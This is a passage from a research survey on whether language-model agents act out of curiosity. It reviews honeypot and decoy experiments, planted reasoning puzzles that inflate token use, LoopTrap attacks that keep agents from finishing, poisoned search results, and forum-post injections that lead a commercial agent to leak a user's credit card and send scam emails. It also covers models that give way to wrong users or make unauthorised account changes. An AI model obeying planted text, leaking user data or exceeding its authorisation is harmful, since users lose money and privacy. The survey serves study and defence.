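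The models were especially likely to take obvious bait. They took fake passwords and keys 83–100% of the time, whereas people often recognised a file called passwords.txt as a trap. When a text contained both a trap and a real weakness, people were 22% less likely to mark the weakness than when there was no trap. The models marked it about as often with a trap as without one, since they could mark both.

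### Naming a trap and taking it anyway

Prinos and colleagues also read the reasoning that models wrote before answering. When a model named a trap in its reasoning, it still attacked 73.4% of the time and avoided the trap only 20%. Models that named traps more often were no better at avoiding them. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned a trap in 98% of cases and fell for 73%, while Llama 4 Maverick mentioned one in 10% and fell for 68%.

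In one example from the white paper, a model described passwords.txt as an obvious honeypot, then marked it for attack. Other examples are less striking. Kimi K2.5 correctly identified two lines as traps, then attacked a third, which it took to be a real server address. This also counted as falling for a trap it had recognised, although the model had not suspected the line it attacked. Claude Opus 4.7 thought an ancient version number was either a promising weakness or possibly a honeypot, and decided it was worth probing. Its uncertainty was reasonable, because Kahlhofer and colleagues use the same version number as a real weakness elsewhere in the questionnaire.

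The 73.4% therefore probably includes at least three kinds of case: the model attacked something it had identified as a trap, it was unsure whether something was a trap, or it spotted one trap but missed another. Only the first kind shows a gap between recognising a trap and avoiding it.

The questionnaire also did not penalize models for attacking a trap, since marking a honeytoken set off no alarm and did not end the attack. In *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers*, the security blogger hrbrmstr (2026) points out that each model answered in a single turn, with one fixed prompt and no tools or memory. A model that planned its own attack might treat a suspected trap quite differently.

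Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, tested live agents by planting fake pages and fake secrets in vulnerable web applications and moving any intruder that touched them to an isolated copy of the application. Their attacker was ARTEX, an open-source system of several cooperating agents that criminals and spies have used in real break-ins. Its instructions were to be sceptical of conveniently placed shortcuts and to check them. It still reported a planted secret as genuine on 30 of 120 tasks, including 20 where it had not broken into anything and the bait alone had fooled it.

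In five of the 30 reports, ARTEX labelled one trap a decoy but believed another, as Kimi K2.5 had. This shows that the habit carries over from questionnaires to live attacks, but failing to recognise every trap is less puzzling than walking into a known one.

### Bait beside the path and bait on it

The placement of bait can matter more than how tempting it is. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) asked a model with 9.7 billion parameters to get protected records out of a small web service. The service had a real flaw, a debugging page that revealed a working key, as well as decoys, including a backup file with a fake key. In both sessions with decoys, the agent found the real key, fetched the records in six requests and did not access any decoys.

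Ghifiardi then put the bait on the agent's path by replacing the real key on the debugging page with a fake one. A different model, with 4 billion parameters, used the fake key in 19 of 20 sessions. In the remaining session, it read the page but presented some other key.

These results suggest that the agents were searching for a key and stopped when they had one. A curious agent might also have opened the backup file, just to see what was in it. But the comparison is weak, because only two sessions had optional decoys and Ghifiardi changed the model and the instructions as well as the position of the bait. In the second experiment, the prompt told the agent which pages to look at. Following instructions could therefore explain why it read the page, but not why it used the key.

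Defenders can also design bait around the ways language models differ from people. *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) describes defences that exploit the models' biases, limited memory and way of splitting text into tokens. These defences hide valuable files by misdirection, use honeytokens made for language models to lure and expose attacking agents, and catch the agents in loops that use up their time. The paper reports that the defences protected all eleven practice machines on which they were tested. The results show that a defender can distract such agents and steer them towards a chosen object, but the agents were looking for a way in because that was their task.

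Taking bait that contains hidden commands is even weaker evidence of curiosity, because the agent has followed an instruction from the wrong source. According to *Say Shibboleth* (2026), the first honeypots designed for language models, in late 2024, used such commands to make an attacking agent reveal or sabotage itself, and developers increasingly train models to resist them. Ghifiardi deliberately left hidden commands out, so the fake key could attract the agent only by looking useful.

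### When suspected bait is worth a try

An agent can have good reasons to take bait that it suspects. Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots*, treat this as a problem of spending a limited budget. Their attacking agent faces 20 machines, of which 12 are real and 8 are honeypots, and it pays for every piece of text that the language model processes. Before entering a machine, it estimates the value of doing so as

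r = b·V − (1 − b)·P

where b is a score from 0 to 1 for how genuine the machine looks, V is the severity of its weakness, also from 0 to 1, and P is the penalty for entering a honeypot. The agent also subtracts an amount for what it has already spent on that machine.

Xie and colleagues set P at 0.438. For a machine with the most severe weakness, the value is positive whenever b is above 0.438/1.438, or about 0.30. By this formula alone, the agent should enter some machines that look more like honeypots than real ones. In practice, it first rejects any machine with a score below 0.5, then checks again once inside and leaves if the machine looks fake. Xie and colleagues found that agents following this policy could use their budget effectively.

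The same formula could explain the questionnaire results. Marking a trap carried no penalty, so P was zero and every line with any chance of being a real weakness was worth marking. A model could call a line "possibly a honeypot" and still attack it without contradicting itself or being curious. If this explanation is right, the models should avoid more of the traps they name when wrong marks are penalized. It would not explain why a model continued to attack lines it was certain were traps.

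Information about decoys can change what live agents do. Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) describes 773 simulated attacks on cloud systems by agents built on seven models. In one test, Tracebit planted a false security report that described the real targets as decoys. With four of the models, 39 of 40 runs reached at least one target without the report, but 2 of 40 did with it. Some agents treated the report as true and stopped early, while there were still real weaknesses they could exploit.

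Tracebit used information to steer the agents away from targets it chose, by making those targets look dangerous, whereas bait makes targets look attractive. Tracebit, which sells decoys, argues that defenders can exploit an attacker's "curiosity" about unfamiliar systems. But exploring a system is part of attacking it, so it does not show an epistemic drive. Tracebit also found that more capable models were harder to deceive.

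Warning agents about deception can sharply change the result. *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) reports that agents correctly identified 97% of honeypots when their prompt explained the telltale signs and 19% when it did not, though it measured whether agents recognized honeypots, not whether they avoided them. hrbrmstr notes that in an earlier Tracebit test, just telling agents about possible decoys greatly reduced their success, including that of Claude Opus 4.7. The questionnaire also asked models to look out for traps, but Opus 4.7 still fell for 77% of them. The difference in cost might explain this conflict, but the two tests also differed in their prompts, tools and kinds of decoy.

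### Telling curiosity from obedience and usefulness

Three changes to these experiments would help to separate the explanations.

| Change | Curious agent | Obedient agent | Agent that only wants to finish its task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove any invitation to search | Still looks | Stops looking | Looks if the bait seems useful |
| Give the agent everything the task needs | Still looks | Looks if its prompt says to | Stops looking |
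| Show the agent what the bait contains | Stops looking | Looks if its prompt says to | Uses the bait if it is useful |

Mouzouni made the first change, and the result counts against curiosity in Claude Sonnet 4. The model could still have a weak drive, because all the prompts in the main experiment told the agent to respect access policies, and it may have been interested in the hidden file but left it alone out of caution.

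Usefulness also poorly explains Mouzouni's flagged runs, unless the agent thought finding clues was its real task. The saved solutions showed that the programming problems were easy enough to solve honestly. Usefulness does explain most of what the agents did in the attack experiments, because they had orders to break in and a leaked password was a sensible thing to try.

Ghifiardi came close to making the second change, apparently by accident. In a test with several attacking agents, he included one legitimate agent whose prompt already contained the correct key. It fetched the debugging page anyway, found the fake key, used it instead of its own and lost its access. In a later test with another model, the legitimate agent saw the fake key but did not use it.

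The first of these agents fetched a page it did not need, as an epistemic drive would predict. Curiosity would not explain why it then used the fake key, which it had already read. The agent may have treated the new key as better or more recent, or it may simply have made an error, since the model has only 4 billion parameters. Because this was a single run, it is not evidence about agents in general, but it is a reason to repeat the test with stronger models.

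None of these studies made the third change, although it would be easy to add to Mouzouni's experiment. An experimenter could paste the hidden file's contents into the prompt, keep the sentence about clues, and see whether the agent still opened the file. If the agent opened it just as often, it was probably not doing so to get information.

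## Language-model agents given puzzles and tasks that never end

A noisy TV holds a curious agent's attention because the agent can't predict what it will show. Planted text can instead keep a language model busy by giving it work to do. Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, and write more when a problem seems harder. Whoever runs the model pays for this text by the token, which is a word or part of a word, and users often never see it. An attacker can therefore waste money and time by making the model reason for longer, even if the answer stays the same.

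### Puzzles planted in a web page

In *OVERTHINK*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) attacked applications that fetch web pages to answer users' questions. The attacker puts a decoy puzzle on a page, along with a reason to solve it. The model works through the puzzle in its hidden reasoning, then answers the user's question, usually as well as it would have without the puzzle.

Three models used an average of 21,080 reasoning tokens on a Sudoku but only 8,923 on a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, so the best decoys were not the ones people would find hardest. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a long task with many small, checkable steps works best, because the model keeps finding mistakes and going back. Most of their tests used small planning problems, and they had a language model write new versions of the ones that produced the most reasoning.

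The table shows how one general-purpose decoy affected OpenAI's o1 on three sets of questions. FreshQA has questions about world facts, SQuAD has questions about short Wikipedia passages, and MuSR has reasoning problems based on long stories.

| Questions | Reasoning tokens without decoy | Reasoning tokens with decoy | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA | 570 | 7,150 | 13× |
| SQuAD | 160 | 7,440 | 46× |
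| MuSR, murder mysteries | 1,300 | 7,710 | 6× |
| MuSR, finding objects | 720 | 7,320 | 10× |
| MuSR, assigning people to teams | 1,180 | 7,540 | 6× |

The model used between 7,000 and 8,000 tokens every time, so the 46-fold increase mostly reflects how easy the SQuAD questions were. The largest increase on MuSR was 12-fold, with o4-mini. On FreshQA, a decoy tailored to the page made GPT-5 use 15,500 reasoning tokens instead of 560, or 27.7 times as many, and its accuracy stayed at 86%. Accuracy usually changed by only a few points, with exceptions such as Claude 3.7, which solved 80% of the murder mysteries without the decoy and 66% with it.

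Kumar and colleagues also planted decoy puzzles in the files that coding agents read. Reasoning rose by up to 12.7 times in OpenCode running the Kimi K2.6 model, 4.3 times in OpenAI's Codex and 2.8 times in Anthropic's Claude Code. All the finished programs still passed their tests. The agents also wrote extra programs to solve the puzzles, so the reasoning figure for Claude Code understates the waste. Claude Code used 4.1 times as many tokens when everything it wrote is counted.

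An attacker doesn't need access to the model under attack. Decoys tuned on o1 made DeepSeek-R1 reason 12 times as long, a slightly larger increase than from decoys tuned on DeepSeek-R1 itself. By contrast, the poisoned images that Zhi and colleagues tuned to attract an uncertain learner stopped attracting it when the model changed. Newer models have not been safer, either. On FreshQA, GPT-5 and the older o3-mini both used about 560 reasoning tokens without a decoy. With the same general decoy, GPT-5 used 3,610 and o3-mini used 2,180.

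### How the defences fared

Three malicious-prompt detectors (Llama Guard, Lakera and GA Guard) flagged none of the decoys, which contain no forbidden content. Kumar and colleagues then tried two ways of cleaning the retrieved text before passing it to the model.

In the first, GPT-4o filtered out text irrelevant to the question. This removed the extra reasoning caused by tailored decoys, but accuracy fell from 60% to 30% or 40% (the paper gives both figures) because the decoy was mixed with facts the model needed. With the general decoy, the filter made things worse. The model still reasoned about six times as long as normal and got every question wrong, which suggests that the filter had kept the puzzle and removed the story.

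Paraphrasing the text did better. It cut reasoning to half the normal amount with the general decoy and to 1.5 times normal with the tailored one, while accuracy fell to 50% and 40% respectively. Kumar and colleagues call the defences largely ineffective, which seems too harsh on paraphrasing. The accuracy figures are unreliable, since in the same test the undefended model scored 100% with the decoy and only 60% without it.

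A simpler option is to ask for less reasoning. Switching o1 from high to low effort roughly halved the reasoning tokens it used with the decoy, from 10,180 to 4,940, but the attack still worked. Without the decoy, o1 used 810 reasoning tokens at high effort and 350 at low effort.

### What a decoy costs and what a budget saves

Kumar and colleagues put the price of GPT-5 at $10 per million output tokens, including reasoning tokens. An ordinary FreshQA question takes 560 reasoning tokens and about 40 for the answer, so it costs 0.6 cents. With the tailored decoy, it costs about 15.5 cents. At the $270 per million they quote for GPT-5.5 Pro, the same token counts would cost 16 cents and $4.20. Researchers call attacks that run up such bills "denial of wallet", and *Persistent Billable State* (2026) examines them in agents that call tools.

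The obvious defence is a fixed budget, which stops the model after a set number of reasoning tokens. Suppose a service running GPT-5 receives 1,000 questions, and the model gives no useful answer if it reaches the limit. 940 of the questions are ordinary and need 560 reasoning tokens each, 50 are hard and need 5,000 each, and 10 come with the tailored decoy and use 15,500 each.

| Limit on reasoning tokens | Cost of reasoning | Hard questions lost | Decoy questions lost |
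|---|---|---|---|
| None | $9.31 | 0 | 0 |
| 6,000 | $8.36 | 0 | 10 |
| 2,000 | $6.46 | 50 | 10 |

The limit of 6,000 removes about 64% of the waste that the decoys cause. The limit of 2,000 saves another $1.90, but mostly by giving up on hard questions, which saves only 3 cents each. Few services would want to lose a good answer to save 3 cents, so the limit should be just above what legitimate questions need. Either limit may also let the attacker prevent answers, because users with decoyed pages got correct but expensive answers without a limit and may now get none. The service could answer those questions again without the retrieved page, if the page isn't essential.

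*Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) recommends budgets that adapt to the difficulty of the question, since a fixed budget may cut off reasoning on hard questions. But an attacker can plant text that makes an easy question look difficult. Kumar and colleagues therefore suggest setting the budget from the user's question alone, which the attacker does not control.

Developers can also train models to be brief. According to *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), training a model to control its own length has cut token use on maths problems by up to 40.9% and slightly improved accuracy. Such training is worthwhile even without attacks, but *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* cautions that nobody has established how well these methods resist an attacker who adapts to them.

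### Nerd sniping

Limiting how long a model can reason may also make it easier to steer. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini against attackers who controlled part of the prompt. In one test, the attacker tried to make the model answer "42" to every arithmetic problem. In another, text planted on a web page told the model to output a particular word. The attacks succeeded less often when the models reasoned for longer, and in many tests almost never. Human attackers needed an average of 11.0 attempts to get a forbidden answer from o1-preview at the lowest reasoning level and 22.6 at the highest.

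Zaremba and colleagues also found an attack they call "think less", in which the attacker adds text that makes the model reason briefly. Other attacks then work better, especially on o1-mini. A developer who sets a very low reasoning budget partly creates the same weakness.

However, Zaremba and colleagues found that at every reasoning level except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases where the model reasoned longest than in cases of typical length. In the longest cases, the model seemed to have become stuck in unproductive loops. The researchers called this "nerd sniping", a joking term for distracting someone with an irresistible problem.

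The two findings are compatible because one concerns how much reasoning the researchers asked for, and the other how much the model used on a particular case. Suppose 5 in 100 attacks are especially confusing, and these also make the model reason longest. At low effort, confusing attacks succeed 60% of the time and the others 20%. At high effort, the figures are 40% and 4%. More effort reduces the success of both kinds of attack and cuts the overall rate from 22% to about 6%. But at either effort level, the attacks that prompt the longest reasoning succeed most often.

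In this example, long reasoning is only a symptom of a confusing attack. It could also help the attack succeed, if repeating the same reasoning eventually leads a model to obey. The published comparison can't separate these explanations, but an experimenter could cut off the longest reasoning in a random half of cases and check whether fewer attacks succeed. An attacker could use a puzzle to make a model easier to steer only if long reasoning is a cause. Zaremba and colleagues suggest that an attacker might get a model to spend its whole budget on something irrelevant to its rules. Their automated attacker sometimes found such a "distraction attack" by itself, but they did not measure how well it works as a deliberate strategy.

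*Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models* (2025) comes closer to combining the two. Its attack hides an instruction to end by choosing a particular wrong option, sometimes alongside a puzzle. A model that obeys has been steered by the instruction, which names the answer. Crediting the puzzle would require evidence that the same instruction works less well without it.

Extra reasoning also has limits as a defence. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Get Rich or Die Scaling* that images altered to mislead a model still fooled a version of o1 39% of the time at the highest reasoning level shown, not much below the starting rate of 46%. In their own experiments, more computation mainly helped models that already had some resistance to such images.

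### Agents that misjudge when they have finished

An agent that uses tools works in a loop of reasoning, acting, looking at the result and deciding whether the task is complete. In *LoopTrap*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attacked that last step by planting text in the material an agent retrieves, to convince it that there was more to do. The planted texts misreported the agent's progress, claimed authority, appealed to the effort already spent, set tasks that depended on each other in a circle, or offered praise or scores.

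The tests covered eight models and 60 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that take several steps and tools to answer. Ten fixed types of planted text made the agents take an average of 2.33 times as many steps. LoopTrap, an automated attacker, identifies a model's weaknesses by asking four trivial questions, each with and without planted text. It then writes text to suit the model and the task, and revises it after failures. With LoopTrap, the agents took an average of 3.57 times as many steps, and up to 25 times as many, and used an average of 3.93 times as many tokens.

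| Model | Steps, fixed texts | Steps, LoopTrap | Tokens, LoopTrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.74× | 4.31× | 4.74× |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.08× | 4.22× | 4.64× |
| Grok 4 | 3.36× | 4.07× | 4.48× |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.50× | 3.87× | 4.26× |
| GPT-4o | 3.08× | 3.73× | 4.10× |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1.73× | 3.34× | 3.67× |
| GLM-5 | 1.31× | 2.61× | 2.87× |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.95× | 2.49× | 2.74× |

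Gemini 3 Pro looked fairly resistant to the fixed texts but did worst against LoopTrap, so a developer who tests only with standard attacks may overestimate a model's resistance. The token figures probably add little to the step counts, because they are almost exactly 1.1 times the step counts for every model, which is oddly uniform for eight separate measurements.

Vulnerability varied by model and by type of question. Kimi K2 Thinking was most vulnerable to text that claimed authority or cited what experts do, while circular and self-checking tasks hardly affected it. Grok 4 was vulnerable to both kinds of attack. Text claiming authority multiplied the number of steps by 3.58 on technology questions but only by 1.68 on maths questions, where an agent can more easily check its answer.

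Xu and colleagues simulated the agents' tools, which may have exaggerated or understated the attack's effect. In one geography task, the agent normally finished in 6 steps but took 24 under attack. It spent many of those steps searching websites for a table of distances that none of the simulated pages contained. On the real web, it might have found the table and stopped, or found more to read.

They tested no defences, but they suggest using a separate program, which the retrieved text cannot influence, to check whether the task is complete. The maths results give this some support, but many tasks have no clear finishing point to check. A limit on the number of steps would work even for those tasks, with the same trade-off as a limit on reasoning.

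LoopTrap's stated aim is only to raise costs, and the measurements show distraction. In the geography task, though, the agent also followed a list of stages that the attacker had written, so the attacker chose some of its actions. The extra searches were harmless.

### Signs that slow a robot

Delays matter more when a machine has to react quickly. In *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems*, Han, Wu and Chen (2026) asked three models that take both images and words to choose a driving action in 3,000 road photographs, each with a patch of text pasted onto it. They generated the text with a search program that combined parts such as a moral conflict, a request for careful reasoning and a rule about the form of the answer. The four best texts slowed the models by 1.15 to 6.96 times on average.

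The researchers also printed a text on a sheet of A3 paper and stood it about two metres from a small robotic vehicle's camera. One model took 4.74 times as long to respond, and the other two took about twice as long. Han and colleagues also pasted decoys from *OVERTHINK* into the photographs, but these had almost no effect on two of the three models. An attacker may therefore need to write text specifically for cameras.

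In one photograph, a model took 8.2 seconds to decide with random text in view and 47.7 seconds with the strongest text. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 110 metres in the shorter time and 660 metres in the longer. Even the shorter time is far too long for emergency braking, so a model this slow could not safely drive a car. The danger is more realistic for robots that normally have a few seconds to decide. Han and colleagues propose time limits with a switch to a simpler, safe policy, but did not test them.

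They counted any large delay as a success, whether or not the decision changed. In the same photograph, a weaker text posing an ethical dilemma did change the decision. The model said the vehicle should swerve, whereas with random text it had said to continue through the junction. Nobody had set out to make it swerve, so this was a harmful side effect of the distraction, but an attacker who could produce it reliably would be able to steer the vehicle.

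### How far the parallel with curiosity goes

A planted puzzle wastes an agent's effort, as a noisy TV does, but most of the evidence suggests that models solve puzzles because they take them to be part of the task, rather than out of curiosity. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, models tended to ignore a decoy puzzle if the text told them to solve it silently and gave no good reason, whereas a model drawn to the puzzle itself would not have needed one. The decoys worked when the text made some small detail of the answer depend on the solution, such as an extra word or the colour of something in a computer game. This also steers the model's answer in a trivial way, because the model obeys the planted instructions.

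The robot experiments support the same conclusion. With random text on a road photograph, the three models took between 0.97 and 1.04 times as long as usual. An agent that rewarded itself for novelty might well dwell on such unusual text.

Training could still have given models a habit that resembles curiosity. *Inducing Overthink* (2026) suggests that reinforcement learning may accidentally reward models for writing at length and re-examining their reasoning when they are uncertain. *When Reasoning Goes Astray* (2026) notes that a missing premise can prolong fruitless reasoning. A question with a missing premise is perhaps the closest thing to a noisy TV for a language model, because no amount of thought will supply the missing fact. But a model that keeps thinking about it may only be trying to finish its task. A curious model should also work on an unanswerable question that it came across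 but that nobody had asked it to answer.

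## Agents on the open web: planted pages, crawler traps and incidents

In most of the tests described so far, a researcher put the bait where the agent was already working. An agent that searches the web chooses which pages to read, but other people write those pages, and some may write them for agents to find.

Information-seeking can play different roles when an agent on the open web goes wrong. It is the cause if the bait attracted the agent by being new or informative. It is a necessary step if the agent came across the planted page while looking up something it needed for its task. It is incidental if the attack would have worked just as well on an agent that looked nothing up.

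### Planting answers to the next question

A search agent asked to recommend a product usually searches, reads some results, and searches again to fill gaps or check a claim. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who publishes pages for both the original search and the follow-up searches the agent is likely to make. When the agent checks a doubtful claim, it finds more of the attacker's pages.

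The researchers placed a program between the agent and Google, and put nothing on the real web. The program returned saved search results, with one or three of the ten or so replaced by planted pages. The agent's first search always returned planted pages. Related follow-up searches could return them too, but searches on other subjects went to live Google and got clean results.

The researchers tested 13 models on 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. Each model answered every question once with clean results and six times under different attacks. An attack succeeded if the final answer recommended the attacker's chosen product or service.

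| What the attacker planted | Success, average of 13 models | Success, Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction hidden in a page's code | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| A false statement hidden in a page's code | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| A false claim in the search summary but not on the page | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| One page posing as an institution | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Three pages that seem to agree independently | 24.8% | 72.7% |
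| An institution's page, a review citing it, and a forum post citing both | 37.2% | 65.9% |

The most successful attacks gave the agent false evidence rather than instructions. Chen and colleagues argue that safety training teaches models to refuse suspicious commands but does little to protect them from false evidence. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, was eight times as likely to fall for a hidden statement as for a hidden command in the same place. Good's theorem doesn't protect such an agent, because the agent doesn't know who produced the evidence or why.

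In further tests on Gemini 3 Flash, the number of apparently separate sources mattered most. The attack succeeded 39% of the time with one planted page from the "agreeing" set, 55% with two and 77% with three. Neither repeating the same page nor moving the pages up the list of results helped the attacker.

Agreement between sources is good evidence only if they are independent. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 10% chance that an unfamiliar brand is good, and a favourable review is three times as likely if the brand is good than if it is bad. Three independent favourable reviews should raise the chance to 75%. If one honest reviewer wrote all three under different names, they count as one review and should raise it only to 25%. If the seller wrote them, the chance should stay at 10%.

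Larger models did better than smaller ones from the same developer.

| Family | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Sonnet 4.6: 0.0% | Haiku 4.5: 12.5% |
| GPT | 5.4-mini: 0.8% | 5.4-nano: 6.4% |
| DeepSeek | V4-Pro: 9.1% | V4-Flash: 20.1% |
| Gemini | 3.1 Pro: 21.2% | 3.5 Flash: 25.8%; 3 Flash: 31.4% |

Attacks on the other four models, from four more developers, succeeded between 7.2% and 17.4% of the time. Capability is a poor guide to vulnerability when comparing models from different developers. Gemini 3.1 Pro endorsed the attacker's claim more than three times as often as GPT-5.4-nano, a much smaller model.

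Searching more did not make a model safe. DeepSeek V4-Pro made 4.9 searches per question, about a third of them on live Google, and 9.1% of attacks on it succeeded. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made 2.3 searches per question and resisted every attack, often because it detected that the planted pages looked coordinated. GPT-5.4-mini made only 1.4 and seems to have relied mostly on what it had learned in training. The results also do not show that searching more is dangerous, because every agent encountered planted pages on its first search.

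Even when the attacker's pages cited one another but failed to get the agent to recommend the product, the answer moved substantially towards the attacker's claim in 15% of cases. Some of these shifts may be ordinary variation between answers, since hidden instructions, which almost never succeeded, produced shifts as large in 2.5% of cases.

Asking a model to review its own answer may not reveal that the answer is corrupted. On the technology questions, models gave their own corrupted answers an average credibility score of 0.61 out of 1, while an outside judge gave them 0.30. A prompt telling the agent to examine its sources and look for agreement between them helped more, cutting the attack's success rate from 31.4% to 24.6% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 17.4% to 6.1% for MiniMax-M2.7.

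These attacks depended on the agent searching the web, but it had to search because the user had asked for a recommendation, so the searching is not evidence of an epistemic drive. The success rates also apply only when the attacker has already got the pages into the search results. If an attacker managed this for only 1 search in 100, a success rate of 31.4% would fall to about 0.3% of all searches. Chen and colleagues warn against reading their figures as predictions for the live web.

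### Telling a correction from a manipulation

In a smaller test, Chen and colleagues asked models to recommend add-ons for OpenClaw, an open-source program that gives a language model memory, messaging and tools. They planted three pages praising an add-on that did not exist. GPT-5.4-mini had resisted nearly every earlier attack, but in all ten scenarios it recommended the fake add-on and gave the exact command to install it. The model may have had too little information about such a new product to reject the pages' claims.

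Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended the fake add-on, but an agent can resist manipulation by rejecting everything. When the search results were clean, Sonnet gave no useful answer in any of the ten scenarios, and in eight of them it rejected OpenClaw or its real add-ons as fake or unsafe.

Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, published in October, propose a way to measure the difference. They first found questions that a model consistently got right and others that it consistently got wrong. A simulated user then disagreed with the model's answer and pushed for another one, which was wrong for the first set and right for the second. Let H be how often the model gives way when the user is right, and F how often it gives way when the user is wrong. Two numbers summarise its behaviour:

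d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½·[z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The model tells correction from manipulation better when d′ is higher. It gives way more readily, whoever is right, when c is lower. Three invented agents show why both numbers matter.

| Agent | Gives way when the user is right | Gives way when the user is wrong | d′ | c |
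|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discerning | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 |
| Gullible | 95% | 80% | 0.80 | −1.24 |
| Stubborn | 20% | 5% | 0.80 | 1.24 |

A test that counted only successful manipulations would rank the stubborn agent first, even though that agent is no better than the gullible agent at judging the user's claims.

Of the seven models tested, only GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna Pro discriminated well (d′ between 1.5 and 1.8). They gave way to a wrong user in at most 25% of conversations. Depending on the kind of pressure, the three Ministral models gave way in 53–81% of conversations, DeepSeek-V3.2 in 55–97% and Llama 3.3 70B in 96–100%.

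Stronger wording generally made little difference, though it made the GPT-6 models less likely to give way. Citing a textbook that the model could not look up had more effect, making five of the seven models more likely to give way and four of them worse at telling whether the user was right. They got worse even though the textbook was real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong, which gave an extra clue to any model that recognised the real titles.

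An agent with a search tool could look up the citation, but an attacker who expects this can publish a page that seems to confirm it, as Chen and colleagues' attacker does for follow-up searches. A search tool therefore helps only if the agent can find a source the attacker does not control.

An agent that gives way in an argument also won't necessarily break its rules. Basta and colleagues had the models act as customer-support agents that were allowed to change an account's email address only after the system had verified the user. Five models, including Llama and DeepSeek, never made or claimed to make an unauthorised change in 960 conversations each. Ministral 3B made or claimed to make one in 58 of 672 conversations, mostly after the user claimed to have authority. A clear rule and a trustworthy verification message may have protected the other models better than their own judgement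 would have.

Telling models to change their answers only for good evidence mostly made them less likely to change their answers, whether or not the user was right. When users claimed authority, this instruction reduced how often Llama gave in to wrong users from 97% to 11%, but it also reduced how often Llama accepted valid corrections from 99% to 38%.

Information-seeking was incidental in this study, because the user brought the claims to the agent and the agent could not search for anything.

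### Forum posts that led an agent to a scam

*Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks* (Li, Zhou et al., 2025) describes an early test of commercial agents. The researchers built a website for a fictional refrigerator and posted about it on Reddit. The posts told agents to visit the website and complete the user's request there. The researchers used a fictional product so that ordinary shoppers would not come across the posts.

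In all ten trials in which Anthropic's Computer Use agent came across a malicious post, it followed the link and gave away the user's address and credit card number. Similar posts got it to download and run an untrusted file in ten of ten trials, and to send scam emails from the user's account in ten of ten. MultiOn, another commercial agent, also fell for several attacks, but it went offline before the researchers could record how often the attacks succeeded.

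When Li and colleagues gave the Computer Use agent the website's address directly, the attack failed in all ten trials. They conclude that the agent trusted Reddit and extended this trust to the website. But the Reddit post also contained an instruction that the direct link lacked, so the instruction might explain the difference. Putting the same text on an unknown website could test this.

The attackers did not need to arouse the agent's interest, since the posts that worked best had no pictures and gave little reason to visit the website. The website did offer "detailed technical specifications" to anyone who filled in its form. This resembles the stranger's offer to open an envelope in return for a confidential letter, and a curious agent might have accepted to get the information. But the agent got the same offer when it arrived by the direct link, and in that case the attack failed every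 time.

A shopping agent has to look for products, so information-seeking was a necessary step, but the more likely cause was obedience or misplaced trust. The trials also began with the agent already at the post, so they do not show how often an agent would find such a post. Even when an agent finds one, ten successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 70%.

In a separate test of PaperQA, an agent that answers questions from scientific papers, Li and colleagues added one document to a collection of more than 10,000 chemical recipes and described its method as the most efficient. When a user asked for the best method, the agent retrieved the planted document in all 100 trials, although the collection also contained ordinary recipes for the same chemical. An attacker who can guess the wording of a question can therefore reach even an agent that searches only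 for what the user asked.

### Crawler traps

A web crawler is a program that copies pages in bulk, for example to train a language model. It keeps a list of addresses, fetches the page at one of them, adds any new links to the list, and repeats. A website can trap a crawler by answering each request with a page of new links, so the list never runs out. An online calendar with a "next month" link may do this by accident, leading the crawler through centuries of empty months.

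Such a crawler behaves like an agent that gets a novelty bonus only for its first visit to each address. Every new address has a visit count of zero, so even a worthless page brings the bonus. If each page links to ten new ones, 10,000 pages are exactly four links away from the first.

Cloudflare's *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (2025) describes a trap of this kind in commercial use. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, said AI crawlers sent it more than 50 billion requests a day, just under 1% of its total. Some crawlers ignored websites' requests not to be copied. When Cloudflare blocked these crawlers, their operators noticed and changed tactics, so Cloudflare decided to waste the crawlers' time instead.

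When a website's owner switches the feature on, Cloudflare adds links that human visitors can't see to the site's pages, and shows them only to suspected crawlers. The links lead to a network of pages that a language model wrote in advance. Cloudflare filled these pages with real scientific facts unrelated to the website to avoid spreading misinformation.

Such facts could distract even a crawler that ignores random noise, and they are useless to an operator who wants the website's own articles.

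Information-seeking is the cause here, because the crawler follows the links only to collect pages it has not seen. Whether this counts as an epistemic drive depends on how one describes the crawler's task. If the task is to fetch every unseen page, the crawler is doing what it should. If the task is to gather useful text, it seeks more information than the task needs because its operator chose a poor rule.

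Such a maze mainly distracts crawlers, but it also steers them a little. Cloudflare reasons that no person would go four links deep into it, so a visitor that does is almost certainly a program. Cloudflare then uses this behaviour to recognise the crawler elsewhere.

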